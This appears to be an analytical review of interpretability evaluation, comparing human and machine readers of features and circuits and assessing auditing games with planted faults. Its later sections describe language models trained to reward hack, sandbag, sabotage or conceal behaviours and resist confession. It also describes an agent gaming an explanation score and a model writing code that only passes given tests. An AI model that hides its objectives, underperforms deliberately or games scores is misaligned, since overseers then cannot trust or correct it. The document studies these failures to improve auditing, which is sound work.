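The dispute about networks trained on group operations shows how long a careful explanation can take to settle. Suppose such a network receives two shuffles of five objects and has to name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one and then the other. The account by Chughtai and colleagues uses matrices. A 5×5 grid can represent a shuffle by having a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if object $j$ moves to place $i$. Multiplying two grids gives the grid for the combined shuffle.

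Stander and colleagues explain the network using cosets instead. For instance, the 120 possible shuffles form five cosets of 24 according to where the fifth object ends up. A network can identify the answer without multiplying matrices by dividing the shuffles in several such ways and computing which coset contains the answer each time.

The two accounts partly describe the same pattern. The shuffles that move the fifth object to place 2 are exactly those whose matrix has a 1 in row 2, column 5. A neuron that tracks this coset therefore also tracks a matrix entry, so evidence for one account can look like evidence for the other. A third team eventually found an account that covers both. The first account might have been accepted for much longer if nobody had thought of an alternative.

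### Boxes drawn by people and by machines

Fully annotating one attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Patel and colleagues tested whether GPT-5 mini could do the grouping instead, using 15 graphs that people had already annotated. They scored the groups with two tests.

In the feature test, a language model was given a description of a group and ten feature descriptions, and had to pick the one feature that belonged to the group. In the text test, it was given ten snippets and had to pick the five that activated features in the group. When the machine was given only the 50 most influential features, it grouped about as many as people did.

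| Who made the groups | Features grouped per graph | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| People | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Machine, from the top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Machine, from all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random grouping | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

The machine did much better on the feature test, but it had an advantage because it had grouped the features by their written descriptions, and the test measured whether those descriptions went together. People may have grouped features by their connections in the graph, or by a property that mattered only for that prompt, as with the "synergy" feature. The scores were almost equal on the text test, which relied more directly on what activated the features. Two other language models gave similar results as judges, so the results weren't simply due to GPT-5 mini favouring its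 own work, though these models judged the same groups and descriptions.

The scores also don't assess people's own labels, because a language model wrote the group labels for both sides. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares human and machine labels for just eight groups in a state-capitals circuit. It measures how well each label predicted which words in the prompt drove the group and how the group affected the output. For the words, the average correlation with the correct values was 0.779 for human labels and 0.774 for machine labels. For the effects, it was 0.648 for human labels and 0.812 for machine labels. The machine's lead on effects may be partly due to selection, since the system writes several candidate labels and keeps the one that scores best.

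Neither comparison shows who was right about how the model works. Patel and colleagues demonstrate this with about 200 addition problems. Earlier work had found that language models add by estimating the rough size of the sum while separately working out its last digit. Of the machine's 1,885 group names, only 12 referred to any arithmetic mechanism, and most were like "plus sign" or "digit tokens". Yet on the 20 graphs the researchers scored, these groups got 87% on the feature test and 70% on the text test. A group of features that all respond to plus signs is coherent, but it doesn't explain how the model adds.

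Automation also moves some of the human choices into the instructions. Patel and colleagues gave the machine the prompt and the model's most likely answers, and asked for a "cohesive attribution graph" in which each group had to feel connected to the others, "not like an isolated curiosity". This is sensible for producing readable diagrams, but it could be a serious drawback for an auditor, because a feature with no obvious reason to be active may be the most important one in the graph.

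No published study seems to have had independent readers annotate the same attribution graph, so the 15 human groupings can't show how much one person's boxes would differ from another's. If two experts differed from each other as much as either differed from the machine, the gap on the feature test would be weak evidence about human skill.

### What interventions can confirm

The best defence of these diagrams is that researchers can test them on the original model. Birardi and Paulo tested the Dallas diagram using prompts about cities in the 49 other states. They suppressed the features for each state and amplified the Dallas features to see whether the model would answer "Austin".

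It did so for 38 of the 49 states when the researchers used the Dallas groups that a person had made, and for 40 when they used the automatic ones. Random features never worked, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, worked for at most six states. The researchers counted a success if any of several combinations of groups worked, which inflates the figures somewhat. In both cases, they used automatic groups for the other 49 states because no human versions existed. Even so, the difference from random features is strong evidence that the labels identify features connected to Texas and Austin.

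The experiment is much less informative about the diagram as a whole. One version had 21 features in five boxes and the other had 458 in eight, but they passed almost equally often. An intervention can show that a box matters without showing that it contains the right features or that nothing important is missing.

The results of interventions also need interpreting. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they suppressed the features for the final 6. The model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to itself for the last digit. That fits the idea of a separate route for the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The researchers caution against reading too much into such numbers. Their case for separate routes rests more on the broader finding that suppressing either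 digit disrupted the route for the last digit and left the route for the rough size of the sum mostly intact.

Many practitioners make only modest claims for these diagrams. Patel and colleagues treat circuit tracing as a way to generate hypotheses. They cite earlier attribution graphs suggesting that a model plans its rhymes in advance, a possibility other researchers then studied in detail. A hypothesis only has to be worth testing, so debatable choices by the person who drew the diagram matter less. The same diagram would need much stronger support if it were used as evidence that a model is safe.

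Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had a language model pick ten for review, and found two of them interesting. One was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma completed with "Fork". Features related to rivers were active although the prompt never mentions water, and when the model continued, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". The researchers suggest that the model was planning ahead. But "North Fork" is a common name for a river, so the features might reflect that association without any plan. Suppressing them and checking whether the model still names a river would be a first step towards finding out.

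## Do experts read better, and do machines?

Most people who label features and draw circuit diagrams are specialists, and the case for inspection depends on their expertise. In a 2026 study, Parkhamchuk and Payne had interpretability researchers and two automated systems explain 27 features of Gemma 2 2B, and the researchers did much worse than both systems.

One of the automated systems was Delphi, a standard software library that shows a language model text that activates a feature and prompts it to describe the pattern. The other was an AI agent that could also run experiments, such as writing new text to see whether it activated the feature, or amplifying the feature to see how the output changed. The experts could run the same kinds of experiments on Neuronpedia.

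### Scoring an explanation

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) introduced Delphi in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, along with a score called *detection*. It works in four steps.

1. Software collects snippets of text that activate the feature and snippets that don't.
2. A language model, the scorer, reads the explanation and the snippets without knowing which are which.
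3. For each snippet, the scorer predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
4. The score is the share of correct predictions. Guessing would get about 50% if half the snippets activate the feature.

A second score, *fuzzing*, works the same way, except that the scorer judges whether highlighted words activate the feature. The embedding score uses a small model to measure whether the explanation is closer in meaning to the snippets that activate the feature than to those that don't.

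| Who wrote the explanations | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Features on which they scored best |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 1 |
| AI agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 13 |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 13 |

If all three were equally good, the experts should have come first on about nine features, so their result is probably not due to chance. Either the experts understood the features less well, or the scorer penalises the way they write.

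A feature for the phrase "so far" supports the second interpretation. Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the feature is active on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date". The expert's explanation scored 59%, although it covers everything in Delphi's and more.

If half of the test snippets activated the feature, Delphi's explanation can have missed at most 5% of them, so nearly all of them must have contained "so far". A scorer that applied the expert's explanation correctly would have identified these too, and would rarely have been wrong about the others, because few random snippets contain "thus far" or "to date". The scorer probably misapplied the explanation. It may have treated any "so" or "to" as activating the feature, in which case it would have marked almost every snippet as active.

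Parkhamchuk and Payne think this is a general problem. Experts who look beyond the strongest examples find that the weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total, are much noisier. An accurate explanation therefore needs qualifications, which confuse the scorer.

Another result is harder to explain this way. The experts linked one feature to grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, and their explanation scored 30.5%. A scorer that was only guessing should have been right about half the time, so something about this explanation led it to the wrong snippets. Parkhamchuk and Payne say that the explanation was accurate when they tested it by hand.

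There are other reasons to doubt that the experts were so much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, wrote the automated explanations and scored all the explanations, so it may have favoured its own style. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations from two other language models scored about as well as a person's. The experts also did almost as well as Haiku on the embedding score, but this is weak evidence because that score had a correlation of only 0.32 with people's ratings of explanations.

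High scores also don't guarantee good explanations. Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's explanations of 50 features against their own criteria. Among other things, an explanation had to cover most of a feature's activations, have clear limits and mention any effect on the output. Nineteen explanations (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven didn't mention that the feature was mainly about the output, three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong.

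The agent had learned to optimize for the score. In one case it reworded an explanation 45 times for a gain of about two points, without investigating the feature any further. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the highest-scoring one beat both the agent and Delphi.

The experts wrote their explanations to meet Parkhamchuk and Payne's criteria, so it would be circular to call them better for meeting those criteria. A fairer test would ask people to use each kind of explanation to predict which text activates the feature. Without that test, we can't tell who understood the features better. The results mainly show that Claude Haiku 4.5 couldn't use the experts' explanations.

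Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that many features have no short, accurate description. The best explanation of each feature averaged 91.6% for the five features most concentrated on a single word, but 76.7% for the five most diffuse. The lack of a short description might explain why the agent didn't beat Delphi, but not why the experts did so much worse on the same features. Other agents have had more success. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* describes one that improves on single-attempt explanations by testing competing hypotheses. *Multi-shot AutoInterp* proposes that some features may seem uninterpretable only because readers get one attempt and no chance to experiment.

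### Experts and lay readers

Few studies compare experts with lay readers directly, and those that do are small and mostly about images. Borowski and colleagues expected experts to be better at using reference images to work out which photograph activates a unit. In their experiment with 23 people, the two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). But anyone familiar with image networks counted as an expert, and a study this small could easily miss an advantage of several percentage points.

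The experiment with patches in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* compared 50 online participants per condition with two experts, the paper's first authors, who had helped design the task. The experts did only 1–6% better. The task may have given them little chance to use their expertise. Someone who ignored the reference images and always chose the copy with the main object uncovered would have been right about 63% of the time, not far below the 67% that online participants scored with feature visualisations.

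Experts may be better at recognising an explanation that has nothing to do with the network. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification*, Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) asked five lay people and five people who had published on explainable AI to rate 30 explanations each. Some were captions from a system with no access to the classifier's workings, and others came from a system that identified the neurons behind the classifier's answer.

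Experts rated the neuron-based explanations 1.66 points above the captions on a 1-to-5 scale for insight into the decision, compared with only 0.80 points above for lay people. The experts were probably right to see a large difference. When people used the neuron-based explanations to choose neurons to disable, the classifier changed its answer 66% of the time, compared with 20% for the captions. But with five people in each group, one or two unusual raters could account for much of the gap between experts and lay people. Agreement between raters was also modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.53.

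None of these three studies let experts choose their own examples or run experiments, the tasks where training should help most. Researchers who publish circuit analyses do both, and their labels can still be doubtful. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent explain the parts of circuits from six published analyses. One part was an attention head, a component that passes information between words. Its discoverers had called it a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word or word fragment just before the current one.

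The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 pieces of ordinary text. The head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might still describe the head's role in the original task, but anyone scoring the agent against it would have counted a reasonable doubt as a mistake.

### How closely machines match people

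Researchers usually justify machine readers by showing that they agree with people. When Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 explanations fitted the text, the ratings rank-correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. In the intruder task, where readers pick the snippet that doesn't activate a feature, Paulo and Belrose found correlations of 0.77 to 0.84 between human accuracy on 56 features and the accuracy of four larger language models. Detection scores for these features correlated at only 0.50 with human accuracy, so machines seem to match people better when both do the same task.

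In *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three people each read text that activated 30 features, wrote explanations, and predicted whether each feature would be active on 15 new texts. Each person's 450 predictions matched GPT-5 mini's 97.3% of the time on average, but the correlation between the human and machine scores for the features averaged only 0.74.

Both figures can be right because the match rate is calculated over individual texts, many of which are easy. For example, one feature is active on words for round shapes, and only five of its 15 test texts describe anything round. The correlation compares whole features, each scored by the share of its 15 predictions that were right. These scores averaged about 92% for similar features, so most features probably had 13 to 15 correct predictions. With scores so close together, changing a single prediction could move a feature far up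 or down the ranking.

Let $d$ be the difference between the human and machine scores for a feature, and suppose that both sets of scores have standard deviation $\sigma$. Their correlation is then

$$r = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(d)}{2\sigma^2}$$

A match rate of 97.3% means about 12 disagreements in 450 predictions. If they fall on 12 different features and go in each direction equally often, $d$ has a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points. The correlation is then about 0.74 if $\sigma$ is 5.8 points, but 0.98 if the features vary more and $\sigma$ is 20 points.

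GPT-5 mini is therefore a good substitute for these readers for measuring how well explanations work on average. It is less reliable for finding the worst features in a generally good set. The correlation is also uncertain, since it ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three people.

### Judges that accept a good story

A machine that agrees with people on easy texts might still accept a convincing explanation of something false. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that process both images and text. Each model judged 180 proposed answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. The researchers varied only the explanation accompanying each answer.

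| Explanation shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The models rejected wrong answers less often when they saw ordinary justifications (by 12.7 percentage points) or step-by-step reasoning (by 13.8). They became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers, but not clearly worse at telling them apart. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the change. Generic text that didn't support the answer had no such effect.

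In a separate test, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object named in the proposed answer, whether or not the answer was right. This lowered the rejection rate for wrong answers by a further 7.2 points. A saliency map could plausibly have a similar effect, because it also draws attention to part of an image without showing that the answer is correct.

Replacing human readers with AI judges would therefore not remove the danger of plausible but false explanations. On these averages, a judge's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1.33 without an explanation and by only 1.24 with an ordinary justification. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling judges to be conservative raised one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered another's by one point, so a developer would have to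 test each judge separately.

These models judged answers about pictures, so the study is only indirect evidence about machines that read features. Detection also gives some protection, because the scorer has to predict what the network does and can be proved wrong. The risk is greater when a model only has to say whether an explanation looks right. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) adds a practical reason for caution. Agents built on stronger models usually proposed well-grounded explanations of circuits, but often failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty.

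### Do people and machines make the same mistakes?

A machine reader that is no better than a person could still provide a useful second opinion if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that each reader is wrong about a share $e$ of cases, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their errors. The share of cases in which both are wrong is

$$e^2 + \rho\, e(1-e)$$

If $e$ is 0.3, both are wrong in 9% of cases when their errors are independent, 19.5% when $\rho$ is 0.5, and 30% when they always make the same mistakes.

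The results from Jin and colleagues suggest that $\rho$ can be high. If GPT-5 mini was wrong on about 8% of the texts, in line with its average score, and people disagreed with it on only 2.7%, they must have made the same mistake on at least 5.3%, or two-thirds of its errors. A person checking its predictions with the same material would therefore catch at most a third of its errors. If people were also wrong 8% of the time, $\rho$ was about 0.8. One likely reason for the shared errors is that some features don't fully follow the pattern in their examples, which would mislead any reader of those examples.

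A second model might be nearly as good as a person for a second opinion. In the intruder task, the larger models' scores correlated at 0.85 to 0.91 with one another, slightly higher than their correlations with human scores. But the human scores came from only 10 to 20 tests per feature, compared with 100 for each model. If true accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points across features, sampling noise alone would limit the correlation to about 0.91 between a person and a model, and about 0.97 between two models. That could explain most of the difference.

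People and machines seem to make some different mistakes. Delphi described one feature as detecting "short substrings", although it was active on tokens ending in "u", a pattern a person could easily see. Parkhamchuk and Payne estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are mainly about the output, and that automated methods get all of these wrong by describing the input instead. An expert recognised that one such feature anticipates words related to applications. The expert's explanation scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%, so choosing by score would have meant discarding the expert's more useful explanation.

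Machines can also catch human mistakes, as the agent may have done with the "previous-token head". But a machine's agreement with published work isn't necessarily independent evidence. Haklay and colleagues found signs that Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind their agent, had memorised the findings for at least one of the six circuits. An agent that has memorised a paper's conclusions can repeat any mistakes in them.

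## Do inspectors find faults that were planted?

Planted faults are a much better way to test people's judgments than published accounts of circuits, because whoever planted a fault knows what it is, while the published accounts can be wrong. People judging an explanation can also accept it because it sounds plausible, but people looking for a fault have to name something that either is or isn't in the network. Safety auditors have much the same job, so planted faults are the most direct test of whether inspection would catch a dangerous flaw.

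### Dog classifiers for sale

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photographs of dogs, a model's breed predictions, and saliency maps made with gradient methods, then rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One model was sound. The others had learned to rely on the background, had learned from wrongly labelled photographs, had random weights in the top layer, or were shown breeds they had not been trained on.

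The sound model got median ratings of 3 or 4, depending on the kind of map, while the model with wrong labels got 1 or 2. People also firmly rejected the model with random weights and the one given unfamiliar breeds. But the maps had little to do with this, because people mostly cited the wrong breed names as the reason for their decisions. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) supports this interpretation with a program trained to spot the labelling fault. The program was right over 95% of the time when given the model's predictions, but only 50–65% of the time when given saliency maps.

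The background fault is a better test of the maps, because a model that relies on the background can still name the right breed. Most people noticed that these maps didn't highlight what they expected. With two kinds of map, the median rating fell from 4 to 2, but with integrated gradients it stayed at 3, and some people still recommended the model. The study gave everyone maps, so it can't show how people would have done without them.

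*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) later added that comparison and also tested whether it helps to know what to look for. The experiment had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group, but not the other, about possible *spurious signals*, which are patterns that predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task, such as a tag in the corner of a photograph.

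Some people saw only the model's predictions. Others also saw saliency maps, the training images that most influenced the model, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user chooses. The table gives the median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
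| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Saliency maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the faulty model, and only when warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people can use explanations to confirm a visible fault they already suspect, but not to find an unknown one.

The warning lowered the TCAV group's median rating of the faulty model by one point, but it lowered their median rating of the sound model by the same amount. They may just have become more suspicious of every model, in which case they would catch more faults only by raising more false alarms. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, though, so the warning could have helped them in a way the table doesn't show.

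Saliency maps can also cause false alarms. In the same paper, the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto X-rays of hands and compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, for models that relied on the tag, and still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for models that ignored it. A reader who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't safely conclude that the model uses it. When the spurious signal was a blurred background, the maps did badly even though the researchers knew where to look.

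*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations and argues that some may be able to detect unknown signals after all. Even if so, a person still has to notice the evidence and act on it, and the participants who weren't warned mostly didn't.

### Forks and cicadas

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, asked people to identify a model's fault, whereas the people who rated dog classifiers only had to decide whether a model was good enough. They planted 12 *trojans* in an image classifier, each of which links a trigger to an unrelated label. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the image, such as a smiley face that made the network label the image a bullfrog. Four were visual styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image. The other four were ordinary objects, so the network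 might label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada.

The researchers first made the task easier for 16 saliency methods by running them on images that already contained a pasted trigger. Only occlusion, a slow method that covers one patch of the image at a time, consistently highlighted the trigger better than a simple edge detector did.

An auditor usually doesn't know what the trigger is, and so has no images that contain it. The main experiment therefore used nine tools that construct or search for images to which the network gives a particular answer. For each trojan, people saw ten images from one tool and chose the trigger from eight options. A hundred people saw the output of each tool, and another hundred saw the output of all nine together.

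Guessing from the list of options would be right 12.5% of the time. Two kinds of feature visualisation and a trojan-detection method called TABOR showed no convincing sign of helping. The most useful tools came largely from research on how to fool networks, but people averaged below 50% with each of them. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports a best result of 49%, with all nine tools together. Corrected for guessing, people knew the trigger about 42% of the time. An auditor would have a harder job, because there would be no list of options to choose from.

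Casper and colleagues compared images made to activate neurons inside the network with images made to activate the output itself. The images for inner neurons helped people less, even though those neurons contributed most to the wrong answer. Studying a few internal neurons may therefore reveal less about a fault than studying what produces the bad output.

No tool was generally successful with the style trojans, although their triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images. People more easily found the ordinary-object triggers, which worked on only 31% to 43%. At least with these tools, how strongly a fault affects a network is evidently a poor guide to whether people will see it.

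A follow-up competition in 2024 offered a prize for any new tool that beat 49%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry set a new record, but that helping people diagnose trojans reliably remains difficult. Style trojans were still hard to identify.

In another challenge, the competition's entrants themselves had to name the triggers of four more trojans in the network, without a list of options. All four triggers were ordinary objects. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* lists two entries that found all four, two that found three and one that found one, a total of 15 correct guesses out of 20.

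A sensible guess can still miss a planted fault. In one case, the hidden trigger was a potted plant, which made the network report a punching bag. One entrant guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves, which the network may well associate with punching bags because the two often appear together in photographs.

The entrants did much better than the crowd workers, perhaps because they could experiment. One of the two perfect scores went to *TextCAVs* (2024), a tool that measures how sensitive a network's answer is to any concept a user types in. It ranked only third at helping crowd workers, who saw a fixed list of its captions and couldn't try their own. However, the secret trojans included no styles, and entrants knew which wrong answer each one produced. The automated version of TextCAVs also searched for concepts that affected this network but not a clean one, and an auditor may not have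 a clean network.

### Human teams and language models

The usual test with language models is an *auditing game*, in which researchers plant a fault in a model and challenge others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known game, which Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They gave a model the objective of *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, and trained it to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the objective.

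That is an impressive result, but four attempts can't establish a detection rate. Suppose that each team independently succeeds with probability $p$. The lower end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of $p$ at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the value at which three or fewer would:

$$4p^3(1-p) + p^4 = 0.025, \qquad 1 - p^4 = 0.025$$

The solutions are about 0.19 and 0.99. The result therefore fits teams that usually fail as well as teams that almost never do.

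Even this interval overstates the evidence, because the teams had different access to the model and so didn't share a single probability of success. All four teams also looked for the same fault, so the game doesn't show how hard other faults would be to find. The number of winning teams also doesn't show how much inspection helped, since a team might discover an objective from a model's answers or its training data without looking at any features.

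*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game with stricter rules. A team of three or four people examined several models, only some of which were sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). To win outright, the team had to assign every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and every innocent model at most 50%, so false alarms counted against them as well as missed faults. They also had to give a referee evidence clear enough to follow.

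Sheshadri and colleagues report that they could not identify the sandbaggers from the models' behaviour alone. This shows a need for tools that examine a model's internals, but it doesn't show that such tools would work. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current methods for studying a network's mechanisms are good enough where behavioural tests fall short.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own procedures. A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models that tried to sabotage the company and also two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others.

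| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saboteurs caught (3 of 3) | 100% | 29% to 100% |
| Harmless models flagged (0 of 2) | 0% | 0% to 84% |

These saboteurs were not trained to hide their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues rightly claim only that their audit would probably detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

### AI auditors

Auditing games with human players are slow, and the same people can't repeat one once they know the answer. AI auditors can, because they can start again with no memory of the last attempt. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such agent, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. The agent worked from the models' answers, so the result isn't evidence of how well auditors can read a model's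 internals.

*AuditBench* compares the two approaches directly. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Some were obvious, such as constant flattery, while others appeared only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in total. They planted the behaviour with either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

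The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool got 16 runs.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were purely behavioural and used a helper model to write many varied prompts. One of them, which gave the audited model unfinished text to continue, raised the success rate to 58.0%, and two others reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat.

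The five internal tools had less consistent effects. Three were a sparse autoencoder, Activation Oracles, and a tool that turns activations in the middle of the network into predicted words. The other two pushed the model's activations in a chosen direction, such as towards honesty.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confessing | Average effect of internal tools on success |
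|---|---|---:|
| Documents | Less effective | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Less effective | About 0 |
| Documents | More effective | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | More effective | −3.8 points |

On average, internal tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit and slightly hurt results with the hardest, but the effects differed greatly between tools. Pushing a model towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model often admitted to faults it didn't have, which misled the auditor. The sparse autoencoder provided little benefit on any of the four kinds of model.

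The autoencoder did help a lot in one case. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation whenever someone mentioned specific legislation. The auditor identified this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with the autoencoder, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it did better with other tools, succeeding in 14 runs with Activation Oracles and in 15 with each of two behavioural tools.

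In another case, a model responded to impossible programming problems by writing code that merely passed the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a good clue, but the auditor followed it up with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

The same thing happened without internal tools. One model grew steadily more enthusiastic during conversations, and the auditor had summaries that described this directly. It mistook the behavior for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Sheshadri and colleagues use the term *tool-to-agent gap* for cases where a tool finds relevant evidence but doesn't help the auditor using it. They suggest the gap may narrow with more capable auditors, which is plausible because the auditor here, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model and far from the best available now.

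These results are only suggestive for human auditors. A person might have thought to test the programming model on an impossible problem, and might also have tired of reading thousands of feature descriptions. None of these studies compared human teams that had internal tools with otherwise identical teams that had only behavioural ones, so how much internal tools help people remains largely unmeasured.

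### What planted faults leave out

*AuditBench* has far more runs than any human game, but only 14 behaviours. With chat alone, the auditor found a model's strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, and its habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. More runs would measure these two rates more precisely, but wouldn't show how the auditor would do on a fifteenth behaviour. If we assume that success rates vary between behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an average over 14 behaviours has a margin of error of about 16 points, however many runs there are. Comparisons between tools are more precise, because every tool was tested on the same behaviours.

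Most of these experiments also tell the inspector that there is something to find. The crowd workers knew that every question had a correct trigger, and the AI auditor had instructions to identify a planted behaviour. In a real audit, somebody first has to suspect a fault. If this happens with probability $s$, and an inspector who suspects a fault identifies it with probability $d$, the overall detection rate is

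$$s \times d$$

An auditing game mostly measures $d$. With invented values of 0.75 for $d$ and 0.4 for $s$, the real detection rate would be 30%.

Knowing about the fault in advance also makes false alarms hard to measure. The crowd workers weren't able to answer that a network had no fault, and the AI auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. The games that include models with no planted fault are better for measuring false alarms, but they have very few such models.

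Researchers don't know whether planted faults are easier to find than natural ones. Casper and colleagues think trojans may be much easier to find because the network learns a strong link between the trigger and the answer. For similar reasons, Sheshadri and colleagues argue that training a language model narrowly on one behaviour changes a small and readable part of its internals, whereas a natural fault might be spread more widely.

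Some natural faults could still be easier to find than planted ones. A model that misbehaves often, and has not been trained against admitting it, might show the fault in ordinary conversation. In *AuditBench*, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest, averaged across tools, although both kinds had the same 14 behaviours. This gap is a reason not to assume either that natural faults are easier to find or that they are harder. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that the measured benefit of a tool can depend heavily on how researchers trained the fault into the model, and may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

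Natural faults can interfere with the scoring. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the quirks Llama already had before any were planted. An auditor who reported one of these would have found a real problem, but the run would have counted as a failure unless another guess matched the planted behaviour.

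## How to measure and improve a reader

A laboratory that relies on people to inspect its models could test those people, as crime laboratories test the experts who compare fingerprints and bullets. Most experiments so far have compared tools or explanations and averaged the results across the people who used them. To test readers, the laboratory would give every reader the same tool and score each one separately.

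### A test that a laboratory could run

The laboratory could, for example, use a five-step test to measure how well its readers can spot a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes a language model misbehave.

1. The organisers write down the question and the permitted answers before anyone sees a model. "Does this model have a hidden trigger?" has a right answer, but "What is this model doing?" is too vague to score.
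2. They collect the cases. Some models have a planted trigger. Others have had the same amount of extra training on harmless text, so that readers can't succeed just by noticing the extra training. The organisers add controls with nothing to find, such as dashboards from networks with random weights or shuffled labels. They also add some ordinary models from the laboratory's own work. Nobody knows the right answers for those, but they show how well readers agree on real material.
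3. Someone who won't be reading gives the cases random code names and shuffles them. Nobody tells the readers how many of the models have triggers.
4. Each reader works alone and states, for every model, the probability that it has a trigger.
5. Once everyone has answered, the organisers calculate each reader's detection rate, false alarm rate and calibration, and the agreement between readers. They will have decided in advance what probability counts as reporting a fault.

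*Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which a company asked firearms examiners to compare four bullets with bullets from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One was obviously from a different type of gun, but 19% of the answers about the other three wrongly reported a match. Error rates on the company's tests are usually 1% or less. Some examiners had assumed there had to be a match, and telling players in an auditing game that a fault exists encourages the same assumption.

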